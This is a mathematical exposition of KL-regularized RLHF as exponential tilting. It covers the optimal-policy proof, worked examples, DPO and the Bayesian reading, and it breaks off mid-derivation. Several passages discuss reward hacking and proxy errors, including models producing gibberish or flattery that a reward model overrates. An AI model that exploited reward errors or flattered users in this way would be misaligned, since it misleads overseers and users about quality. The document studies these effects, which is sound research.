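# KL-regularized reward optimization as exponential tilting of a reference distribution

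## The objective, the penalty and a three-response example

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model so that its outputs score higher on a measure of human preference, called the reward. The usual version maximizes the reward minus a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the starting model. When Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures that movement, the ideal trained model has an exact formula. Its probability for each response is the starting model's probability multiplied by an exponential function of the response's reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. Statisticians call this exponential tilting.

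A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the tokens so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. For a fixed prompt, the model therefore defines a distribution π(y) over complete responses y, which reinforcement-learning researchers call a policy. The penalty discourages the trained model from moving away from the reference policy, π_ref, which is usually the model produced by supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which the model imitates example responses.

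The reward r(y) assigns each response a number, which people find hard to do directly. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI application of the method to text, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that labelers could not make consistent fine distinctions on an absolute scale, so they asked labelers to pick the best of four continuations instead. They then trained a second neural network, the reward model, to predict the picks. For two responses, the standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers y to y′ with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))). A reward gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% preference and a gap of 3 to about 95%. Because the probability depends only on the gap, adding the same constant to every reward leaves it unchanged.

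### Why training needs a penalty

If training maximized only the average reward, the best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

In practice the reward is also imperfect, which makes the result worse. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue passages from novels in a positive tone, using a classifier of Amazon reviews as the reward. Without a penalty, the continuations turned into strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. The text was still gibberish when they added a bonus for varied output.

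A bug in the same project shows that the reward and the penalty have separate effects. A code change flipped the sign of the reward and, by accident, the sign of the penalty too, so the model sought the worst-rated text but was still pulled toward natural language. The labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so while the researchers slept, the model soon began producing only fluent, sexually explicit text.

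KL divergence is the average log ratio of the new policy's probability to the reference policy's, with the average taken over responses from the new policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric. If a policy never gives a response that the reference gives half the time, and keeps the relative odds of the rest unchanged, its divergence from the reference is log 2, about 0.69 nats. If it always gives one response that the reference gives once in 22,000 tries, the divergence is 10 nats. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 10 nats in their experiment with human ratings of sentiment, and for 6 when they asked for vivid description. The divergence is infinite if the policy can give a response that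 the reference could never produce. Language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, though the probability of a long sequence can be "astronomically small" (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

The objective is then

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where the coefficient β is a price, in units of reward per nat. A large β makes departures expensive, and a small β permits aggressive pursuit of reward. During training the charge falls on each sampled response separately: the algorithm subtracts β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) from the reward of y, and over many samples these charges average to the penalty.

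The policy that maximizes J is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)$$

The normalizer Z is the average of the exponential factor under the reference policy. The result requires Z to be finite, which holds whenever the reward has an upper limit. The proof needs little more than the fact that KL divergence is never negative. The formula is much older than RLHF. Dymetman (2026) recounts in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* that physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists had reached it by the mid-2000s, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

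### The example

In this example, a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference policy gives A with probability 0.70, B with 0.25 and C with 0.05, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 3. The best response, C, is also the rarest, and the reference policy's mean reward is 0.40.

With β = 1, the exponential factors are 1 for A, about 2.718 for B and about 20.09 for C. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 0.700, 0.680 and 1.004, which add up to Z ≈ 2.384. Dividing by Z gives the new probabilities, 0.294, 0.285 and 0.421. C, which had a reference probability of 0.05, is now the most likely response. The mean reward is about 1.55, and the KL divergence is about 0.68 nats.

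| β | λ = 1/β | A (r = 0) | B (r = 1) | C (r = 3) | Mean reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 0 | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.524 | 0.308 | 0.168 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.294 | 0.285 | 0.421 | 1.55 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.081 | 0.888 | 2.74 | 2.37 |

At β = 1, the optimal policy has an expected reward of 1.55 and a KL penalty of 0.68, so its objective is about 0.87, compared with 0.40 for the reference policy. Always answering C earns the full reward of 3 but incurs a penalty of log 20, which is also almost exactly 3. The objective is then nearly zero, which is worse than not training at all. At β = 0.5, the penalty per nat is halved, and the optimal policy answers C about 89% of the time.

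The optimization multiplies the probability ratio between any two responses by exp(gap/β), where the gap is their difference in reward. The other responses don't affect this factor. C starts out 1/14 as probable as A, and the factor for this pair is 20.09, so C ends up about 1.43 times as probable as A.

Only B's probability rises and then falls as β shrinks. It is above its reference value at β = 2, lower but still above it at β = 1, and far below it at β = 0.5. A response gains probability over the reference exactly when its reward exceeds β log Z, and this threshold rises as β shrinks, from about 0.58 to 0.87 to 1.56. B's reward of 1 exceeds the first two values but not the third. So a decent response can gain probability under mild optimization and lose it under strong optimization, with its own reward unchanged.

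Real response sets are far too large to list, so the optimum can't be computed this way. Instead, a training algorithm repeatedly samples responses, scores them and adjusts the model slightly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) treats the formula as an idealization. Algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimization, the method Ziegler and colleagues used) approximate it if they run close to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model, so a trained model may still be far from the optimum.

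The formula applies only when the reference is fixed and β is positive, and some current recipes don't meet these conditions. DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two recipes for training models to reason, omit the KL penalty and use clipping, which limits the influence of any one sample on an update. Other recipes keep a penalty but move the reference during training, as *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes. Researchers disagree about whether to drop the penalty. According to *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026), some drop it to allow larger shifts, while others find that a carefully designed penalty improves reasoning and stability.

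### β, λ and best-of-N

Notation varies across this literature. Here β is always the coefficient on the penalty, as it is for Ziegler, Korbak and Dymetman, and λ = 1/β is the tilt strength, the number that multiplies the reward in the exponent. Many authors use β for the tilt strength instead. Shapira and colleagues do, so in their paper a larger β means stronger optimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) do too in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, where they also use β for the amount of noise in people's preferences. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) writes the tilt strength as η. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) uses λ for the penalty coefficient, which is β here. Readers can tell which convention a paper follows by checking whether the symbol multiplies the KL term or the reward.

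Even in the right convention, a value of β means little without the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 over the reference policy's outputs, and for news summaries they set β = 0.1. With these settings, the ideal formula multiplies the odds of one response over another by e¹⁰, about 22,000, when its reward is one standard deviation higher.

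Best-of-N uses a reward without training by drawing N responses from the reference policy and keeping the one with the highest reward. A larger N means stronger optimization. To place best-of-N on the same axis as trained policies, researchers conventionally assign it a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 8 nats for N = 8,192, the largest value Aouad and colleagues tried.

### What the reward gets wrong

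So far the reward has stood for what people want, but Korbak and colleagues note that a reward model is always a proxy for that. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as a sum, U = V + X, where U is the score that training optimizes, V is the true value of the response, and X is the error.

In the three-response example, if C's true value is 0 instead of 3 and the rewards for A and B are correct, then the mean true value equals the probability of B, because A's value is also 0. This probability is 0.25 under the reference distribution, rises to 0.31 at β = 2, then falls to 0.29 at β = 1 and 0.08 at β = 0.5. The mean proxy reward rises throughout, from 0.40 to 2.74, so someone tracking only the proxy would see steady progress.

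Errors like this can come from the human judgments as well as from a faulty network. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarize Reddit posts, labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. The model was mostly copying whole sentences from the post. Copying keeps a summary accurate, but the researchers also suspected that labelers had checked for copied text as a quick test of accuracy, and they concluded that the labelers had measured a different quality from the one the researchers wanted. The judgments were also noisy. When shown four summaries, two labelers agreed on the best one 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

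Experimenters can't observe V directly from a response, so they often use the score from a stronger model in its place and call it the gold reward. Aouad and colleagues, for example, used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label pairs of responses, trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels, and then scored the responses the proxies selected with the large model. This makes the error measurable, but it treats another model's scores as the truth.

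According to Kwa and colleagues, the main purpose of the penalty in RLHF is to limit the damage from X. People rated samples from something close to the reference policy, so the reward model should be most reliable near it, and the penalty keeps the new policy there. The argument is sensible but doesn't guarantee much. In one experiment, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model against a weaker judge, using penalty coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1 as well as no penalty. Evaluation by a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking (high scores without the quality they are supposed to indicate) at every setting. The experiment covered only one pairing of model and judge and one range of β, and a large enough penalty would have stopped the hacking by preventing the model from learning.

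The formula leaves open what happens to properties nobody scored and what happens when the score is wrong. If C is the only one of the three responses that flatters the user, then at β = 1 flattery rises from 5% of answers to 42%, though no one asked for it. In general, the shift depends on how the property covaries with exp(r/β) under the reference policy. As for wrong scores, strong optimization increased error in the example only because the highest score was a mistake. With other errors, the same optimization pressure would have increased value. Over a realistic range of responses, the outcome depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

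## Why the optimum is the reference distribution reweighted by exp(r/β)

We can rewrite the objective so that the policy π appears only in its KL divergence from the tilted distribution π*. That divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the unique best policy. This form also gives the optimal value and exactly how far every other policy falls short of it.

### The proof

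Fix a prompt and take logarithms in the definition π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

The objective J(π) is the average of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses from π. After substituting for r(y), the terms with π_ref cancel:

$$\begin{aligned}J(\pi)&=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]\\&=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right]\\&=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^*)\end{aligned}$$

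Z doesn't depend on π, so maximizing J is the same as minimizing KL(π, π*). This divergence measures how far the policy is from the target, unlike the penalty, which measures how far it has moved from the reference distribution.

What remains is to show that KL is never negative. For any positive number t, log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Set t = π*(y)/π(y) and average over the responses that π can give:

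$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^*)=\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}\;\le\;\sum_y\pi(y)\left(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}-1\right)=\sum_y\pi^*(y)-1\;\le\;0$$

Equality requires π*(y) = π(y) for every response, which completes the proof. The maximum of J is β log Z, and any other policy falls short of it by β KL(π, π*).

Many papers use calculus instead. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), for example, adds a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that probabilities sum to one, differentiates with respect to each π(y) and sets the result to zero. This gives log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + constant, which is the same formula. A zero derivative only identifies a candidate, so a full proof must also show that the candidate is a maximum. This method also doesn't give the shortfall.

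In the three-response example with β = 1, log Z is 0.869. The table compares four policies.

| Policy | Mean reward | KL from reference | J | Shortfall, KL(π, π*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.400 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.469 |
| One third each to A, B and C | 1.333 | 0.481 | 0.852 | 0.016 |
| Tilted distribution π* | 1.549 | 0.680 | 0.869 | 0 |
| Always C | 3.000 | 2.996 | 0.004 | 0.864 |

The last two columns add up to 0.869 in every row, apart from rounding. The uniform policy scores only 0.016 below π*, although it answers C 33% of the time, compared with 42% for π*. The objective is flat near its peak, so a training run can score almost as well as possible and still end up with a visibly different policy.

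The maximum of J, β log Z, is also the threshold from the previous section, so a response gains probability exactly when its reward exceeds this maximum.

### Conditions

The proof divides by Z, so Z must be finite. Dymetman notes that Z is always finite when there are finitely many responses. A language model with a length limit has finitely many responses, and Z is infinite only in idealized models with unbounded rewards.

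This result also requires that the policy can be any distribution, which isn't quite true of a neural network. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2022) covers both the unrestricted case and the case where training can reach only some family of policies. In the restricted case, the best policy in the family is the one with the smallest KL(π, π*), so the tilted distribution π* is still the target, but the network may be unable to match it.

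Matching π* is hard because the formula reweights whole responses, while a language model chooses one token at a time. To follow π* exactly, the model would have to multiply each candidate token's reference probability by the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the reference might finish the response after that token, and then renormalize. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) points out that even computing Z is infeasible.

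*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) works out a case where the reward is the reference model's own log-probability for the response. The optimum is then the reference distribution raised to the power 1 + 1/β and renormalized. With β = 1, this squares the probabilities before renormalizing, so in the three-response example A would rise from 70% to 88%. Tomihari and Sato prove that this generally differs from lowering the sampling temperature, which raises each next-token probability to a power instead of the probability of the whole response. Compared with sampling at a lower temperature, the optimum favors tokens whose continuations are more predictable, and identifying those tokens requires information about what comes later.

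The policy must give zero probability to any response that has zero probability under the reference, since no finite reward can compensate for an infinite divergence. The exponential factor is always positive, so π* gives positive probability to every response that the reference can produce. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that a KL penalty prevents a model from collapsing onto a few outputs, but this is true only in the literal sense that the other outputs keep a nonzero probability. In the example with β = 0.1, the probability of A falls from 70% to about one in a trillion, so in practice nobody will ever see A.

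### Constants, repeated tilts and the cheapest route to a reward

Dividing π*(y) by π*(y′) cancels Z, which is why the change in the odds between two responses doesn't depend on the others.

Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the optimum, because it multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor. The constant can differ between prompts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states this as a lemma. So it doesn't matter that human comparisons leave the constant undetermined under the Bradley–Terry model.

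Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, use this relation between reward and policy to train image generators without estimating Z. They sample several images for one prompt and subtract the group's weighted average reward from each reward. They center β log(π/π_ref) the same way, and the unknown β log Z cancels because it is the same for every image from that prompt. They then train the model to make the two sets of centered values match.

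When tilts are applied in succession, their strengths add. Suppose a developer trains to the optimum with tilt strength λ₁, uses the resulting policy as the new reference, and trains to the optimum again on the same reward with strength λ₂. The final policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp((λ₁ + λ₂) r(y)). In the example, two rounds at β = 1 give A, B and C probabilities of 0.031, 0.081 and 0.888, the same as one round at β = 0.5. Ten rounds at β = 1 are equivalent to one round at β = 0.1.

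KL divergences don't add in this way. In the example, the two rounds have divergences of 0.68 and 0.49 nats from their own references, which sum to 1.17, but the final policy is 2.37 nats from the original reference. A developer who monitors only the divergence from the current reference will therefore underestimate how far the model has moved.

Zhu and colleagues describe this risk in methods that periodically update the reference toward the current model. If the reference follows too closely, the model drifts step by step, which can worsen reward hacking. One of their remedies is an additional KL penalty toward a fixed version of the pretrained model. The ideal formula shows why this helps. Let β_old be the coefficient for the moving reference and β_init the coefficient for the fixed one, and suppose that the moving reference began as a copy of the fixed one and now has tilt strength λ.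 The next optimum has tilt strength

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{next}}=\frac{\beta_{\mathrm{old}}\,\lambda+1}{\beta_{\mathrm{old}}+\beta_{\mathrm{init}}}$$

Over many updates this approaches 1/β_init. Without the fixed penalty, the tilt strength grows by 1/β_old at every update and never stops growing.

The tilted distribution is also the cheapest way, in KL, to reach a given mean reward. If π and π* have the same mean reward, their objectives differ only in the penalty, and the shortfall formula becomes

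$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi^*)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, compares this to Pythagoras's theorem, with KL divergence in the role of squared distance. In the example, a policy that never answers B can match the 1.549 mean reward of π* by answering A 48.4% of the time and C 51.6%. The policy's divergence from the reference is 1.027 nats, compared with 0.680 for π*. The extra 0.346 nats is the policy's divergence from π*.

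For a fixed KL budget, such as the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for, no policy therefore earns a higher mean reward than the tilt that uses exactly that budget. As β varies, the tilts give the best possible trade-offs between reward and divergence. But the reward here is the proxy, so even a policy that achieves the best trade-off may get its high reward by exploiting the proxy's errors.

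### A formula found several times

The oldest version is the Gibbs distribution of statistical physics, which weights each state by exp(−energy/temperature). Energy corresponds to negative reward and temperature to β.

Statisticians arrived at exponential tilting by asking which distribution is closest to a reference among those that meet a constraint on an average. Csiszar credits Kullback, and Kullback and Khairat (1966), with the key theorem. If every distribution in a set gives some function g the same average, and one of them is proportional to the reference times exp(g), then that one is the closest to the reference in KL divergence. With g = r/β, this is the least-KL property above. Csiszar derived the theorem in one step from an identity for the difference between two divergences and extended it to several constraints. His abstract notes that he does not use Lagrange multipliers.

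Dymetman credits this result in control theory to Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), who worked independently. Kappen used path integrals, a technique from physics, and Todorov studied decision problems in which the cost of control is a KL divergence. Ziebart (2010) derived the special case with a uniform reference, where the KL penalty becomes a bonus for randomness.

Jaques and colleagues applied the KL penalty from control theory to sequence models in 2017, and Ziegler and colleagues applied it to human feedback in 2019. According to Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, the 2019 paper mentions the optimal policy briefly, without a derivation or reference. Their 2022 proof is essentially the one above. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues called the result "straightforward to show" and cited earlier work for it.

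Rafailov and colleagues used the formula in reverse, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the closed form as the key idea of their method, direct preference optimization (DPO). The first equation of the proof expresses the reward in terms of the optimal policy, as β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so β log Z cancels. The probability that a person prefers y to y′ then depends only on the two policies:

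$$P(y\succ y')=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)}$$

DPO replaces π* with the network being trained and adjusts it until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. It needs no separate reward model or sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues reported that it matched or beat PPO-based training on summarization and single-turn dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters.

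The inversion works on the example. At β = 1, the log ratio of new to old probability is 2.131 for C and −0.869 for A. The difference is 3, which is the difference between their rewards.

Any policy that gives nonzero probability to the same responses as the reference is an exact exponential tilt of it, with reward β log(π/π_ref). Finding that a trained model is a tilt of its starting model is therefore not evidence of how it was trained. The formula makes a testable prediction only when the reward is known independently of the trained policy.

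### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood, and π* is the posterior. They introduce a binary event, roughly "this response is good", whose probability given a response y is exp(r(y)), with β = 1. The posterior is then the distribution of reference responses conditional on being good. For example, if the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, the posterior is the reference distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive.

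A probability can't exceed 1, so this construction requires every reward to be zero or negative. We can meet this requirement by subtracting the maximum reward from every reward, which leaves the optimum unchanged. In the example, the rewards become −3, −2 and 0, and at β = 1 the likelihoods are 0.050, 0.135 and 1.

These numbers also let us sample from π* without any training. We draw responses from the reference, keep each with probability equal to its likelihood, and discard the rest. The kept responses follow π* exactly. In the example, we keep about 12% of draws at β = 1 and under 6% at β = 0.5. When high rewards are very rare under the reference, we would discard almost every draw.

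According to Korbak, Perez and Buckley, the main benefit of the Bayesian view is that it separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. A bad result can come from a target that doesn't express what people want or from a training method that fails to reach the target, and the two problems need different remedies. The target also needn't involve a numerical reward. To stop a model from cursing, a developer can set the probability of every response with a curse word to zero and rescale the rest.

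They also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Maximizing reward alone leads to the collapse described earlier, while some methods that minimize a divergence but aren't equivalent to reinforcement learning work about as well as RLHF. They conclude that the divergence explains why RLHF works. This is a reasonable argument that the divergence keeps the text fluent and varied, but it doesn't show that the likelihood is evidence about anything, because exp(r/β) comes from a reward model and a coefficient that the developer chose.

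The Bayesian reading clarifies what happens when a developer resets the reference to the trained policy and continues with the same reward. The previous posterior becomes the new prior, and the same evidence is counted again. Ten rounds of training at β = 1 count the reward model's scores ten times. This gives the scores too much weight, just as updating ten times on one witness's testimony would make someone far too confident.

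Korbak, Perez and Buckley acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on settings such as β and doesn't explain why Bai and colleagues (2022) found that mean reward during RLHF training grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The tilt formula partly explains this finding. If rewards under the reference follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, reweighting by exp(r/β) raises the mean reward by σ²/β and gives a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ√(2 KL). But this relationship compares optimal policies at different values of β, while Bai and colleagues tracked policies during training, which may not have been optimal for any β.

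### Responses with equal reward

If two responses have the same reward, their exponential factors are equal, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same under π* as under the reference. The tilt therefore changes only how often each level of reward occurs. Similarly, in Bayesian updating, evidence that is equally likely under two hypotheses leaves their relative odds unchanged.

For any property g of a response, such as its length or whether it flatters the user, this gives

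$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]=\sum_s \pi^*(r=s)\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g\mid r=s]$$

where s runs over the possible reward levels. The averages of g at each level come from the reference and don't change. The overall average can move only if g differs between reward levels, so a property with the same average at every level stays where it was, however strong the optimization.

Suppose response B in the example comes in a plain version with probability 0.20 and a flowery version with probability 0.05, both with a reward of 1. The plain version remains four times as likely as the flowery one at every β, even as B's total probability rises and falls.

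This is a drawback when the reward only checks whether an answer is correct. If the reference produces one valid proof 99 times as often as another, the optimal policy does too. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should examine the target distribution when a model loses variety. They show that when the penalty is weak and all correct answers earn the same reward, the target itself tends to be concentrated, whichever direction of KL divergence the penalty uses. A model whose correct answers vary little may therefore be what its objective specifies.

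Exact ties are common with rewards of this kind but rare with a neural reward model, which gives almost every response a slightly different score. These small differences matter when β is small. If the reward model scores the flowery version of B 0.1 higher than the plain one, then at β = 0.1 the odds shift toward the flowery version by a factor of e, and the plain version goes from four times as common to about one and a half times as common.

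## How the reweighting moves attributes the reward does not measure

Let g(y) be any number computed from a response, such as its length in words, or 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. Even if the reward doesn't measure g, the average of g can change, because the optimal policy reweights every response and may give larger weights to responses with high g than to the rest. The change depends on the covariance between g and the weight, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages.

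### The covariance identity

With tilt strength λ = 1/β, the average of g under the optimal policy is the reference average of g exp(λr), divided by Z. Since Z is itself the reference average of exp(λr), subtracting the old average of g gives

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g]&=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g\,e^{\lambda r}]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{\lambda r}]}{Z}\\&=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(g,\,e^{\lambda r})}{Z}\end{aligned}$$

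Shapira and colleagues prove that this equation holds exactly for every bounded g and every positive λ. Everything on its right-hand side comes from the reference policy and the reward.

In the three-response example, let g be 1 for C and 0 for A and B. At λ = 1, the reference average of g exp(r) is 0.05 × 20.09, or 1.004. The average of g is 0.05 and Z is 2.384, so the covariance of g and exp(r) is 1.004 − 0.05 × 2.384, or 0.885. Dividing by Z gives an increase of 0.371, which raises C's probability from 0.05 to 0.421, in agreement with the direct calculation.

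The covariance is over responses to a single prompt. For a set of prompts, we average the shifts for each prompt. Pooling the responses first can give the wrong sign. Suppose that 10% of responses to an easy prompt contain an apology, and 90% of responses to a hard prompt do. Responses without an apology score 5 on the easy prompt and 0 on the hard one, and an apology adds 0.5 on either. In the pooled data, responses with an apology average 1.0 and the others average 4.5, so apologies appear to lower the reward. But because an apology raises the reward within each prompt, the overall share of responses with one rises from 50% to about 55% at λ = 1.

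The identity also applies to the reward itself. Metelli, Meta and Restelli, in *On the Relation between Policy Improvement and Off-Policy Minimum-Variance Policy Evaluation*, prove a version for any weight that increases with the quantity being optimized. Two increasing functions of the same variable never have negative covariance, so this kind of reweighting can't lower the mean reward. For the exponential weight, the gain is β times the sum of KL(π*, π_ref) and KL(π_ref, π*). In the example at β = 1, these are 0.680 and 0.469, so the mean reward rises by 1.149. The mean of g, by contrast, can rise or fall.

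### How the shift grows with λ

Successive tilts add, so going from λ to λ + δ is the same as taking the current policy π_λ as the reference and tilting it by δ. The identity then gives a change of Cov(g, exp(δr)) divided by the average of exp(δr), both under π_λ. When δ is small, exp(δr) is close to 1 + δr. The constant 1 has no effect on the covariance, and the denominator approaches 1, which leaves

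$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[g]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(g,\,r)$$

At each moment, the average of g changes at a rate equal to the covariance of g with the plain reward under the current policy. If g is the reward itself, this rate is the variance of the reward, so the mean reward keeps rising until every response the policy still gives has the same reward.

The rate form explains why B's probability rises and then falls. When g marks a single response, the covariance is that response's current probability times the difference between its reward and the current mean reward. B has a reward of 1, so its probability rises until the mean reward reaches 1 at λ ≈ 0.65, where it peaks at 31.3%. B's probability then falls, dropping below its original 25% at λ ≈ 1.19.

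For a weak tilt the current policy is still close to the reference, so the shift is approximately

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(g,\,r)$$

The covariance of C with reward is 0.05 × (3 − 0.4), or 0.13. The approximation gives a rise of 1.3 percentage points at λ = 0.1, where the true rise is 1.5, and 13 points at λ = 1, where the true rise is 37. Shapira and colleagues prove that if an attribute's covariance with reward, averaged over prompts, is positive, then the attribute increases for every λ up to some limit. Their theorem doesn't give the limit, which can be very small.

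The approximation is exact at every λ when g and r are jointly normal under the reference. In that case, g is a constant plus a slope times r plus a remainder that is independent of r. The slope is Cov(g, r)/σ², where σ² is the variance of the reward. Tilting does not change the remainder's mean and raises the mean reward by λσ², so the mean of g rises by the slope times λσ², which is λ Cov(g, r).

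In this case the shift in g, measured in standard deviations of g, is ρ√(2 KL), where ρ is the correlation between g and the reward. At the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for, a correlation of just 0.1 shifts g by 0.45 standard deviations. If g is response length, with a standard deviation of 100 words, responses become 45 words longer on average.

### Attributes that are present or absent

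For an attribute that a response either has or lacks, let p be its share under the reference. Let m₁ be the average of exp(λr) among responses with the attribute, and m₀ the average among responses without it. Then Z = p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀, and the new share is p m₁/Z. Subtracting p gives

$$\text{shift}=\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

The tilt multiplies the odds of the attribute by m₁/m₀, so the attribute's share rises whenever m₁ is larger than m₀.

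Shapira and colleagues point out that p(1 − p) is close to zero when the reference policy almost always behaves the same way, and conclude that this effectively eliminates the amplification. That conclusion holds only if m₁/m₀ is moderate. Suppose one response in a thousand has the attribute and m₁/m₀ is 22,000, the factor for a one-standard-deviation reward gap at the settings Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries. The share of responses with the attribute then rises from 0.1% to about 96%.

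The ratio m₁/m₀ can be below 1 at one value of λ and above 1 at another. Suppose 10% of the responses to a prompt contain an analogy. One in ten of these has an excellent analogy and scores 5, and the rest score 0. Responses without an analogy score 1. Responses with an analogy average 0.5, so the presence of an analogy has negative covariance with reward, and the weak-tilt approximation predicts that analogies will become less common.

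Suppose instead that 10% of responses contain a joke. Half the jokes succeed and score +2, half fail and score −2, and responses without a joke score 0, so the covariance between joking and reward is zero.

| λ | Share with an analogy | Share with a joke |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.7% | 10.2% |
| 0.3 | 10.0% | 11.6% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 14.6% |
| 1 | 39.2% | 29.5% |
| 2 | 97.1% | 75.2% |

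Analogies become rarer at first. Their share falls to a minimum of 9.6% at λ ≈ 0.16, passes 10% again near λ = 0.3, and then climbs steeply. The tilt also shifts probability within the group toward the excellent analogies, which have a reward of 5. They make up 10% of all analogies under the reference and 94% at λ = 1. A developer who extrapolated from a weak tilt would predict that analogies have a share of 5.5% at λ = 1, but the true share is 39%.

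Shapira and colleagues give the same construction with the groups exchanged. In their version, responses with the unwanted attribute always score 1 and responses without it occasionally score very high, so the attribute becomes more common under weak optimization and then disappears under strong optimization. The reversal can therefore help or harm, depending on which group contains the occasional very high scores.

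Jokes spread even though they don't raise the average reward, because exp(λr) rewards a success more than it punishes a failure. At λ = 1, a joke that works has a weight of 7.39 and one that falls flat has a weight of 0.14. Their average is 3.76, while every response without a joke has a weight of 1. Carrying the weak-tilt approximation one step further adds the term

$$\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(g,\,(r-\bar r)^2\right)$$

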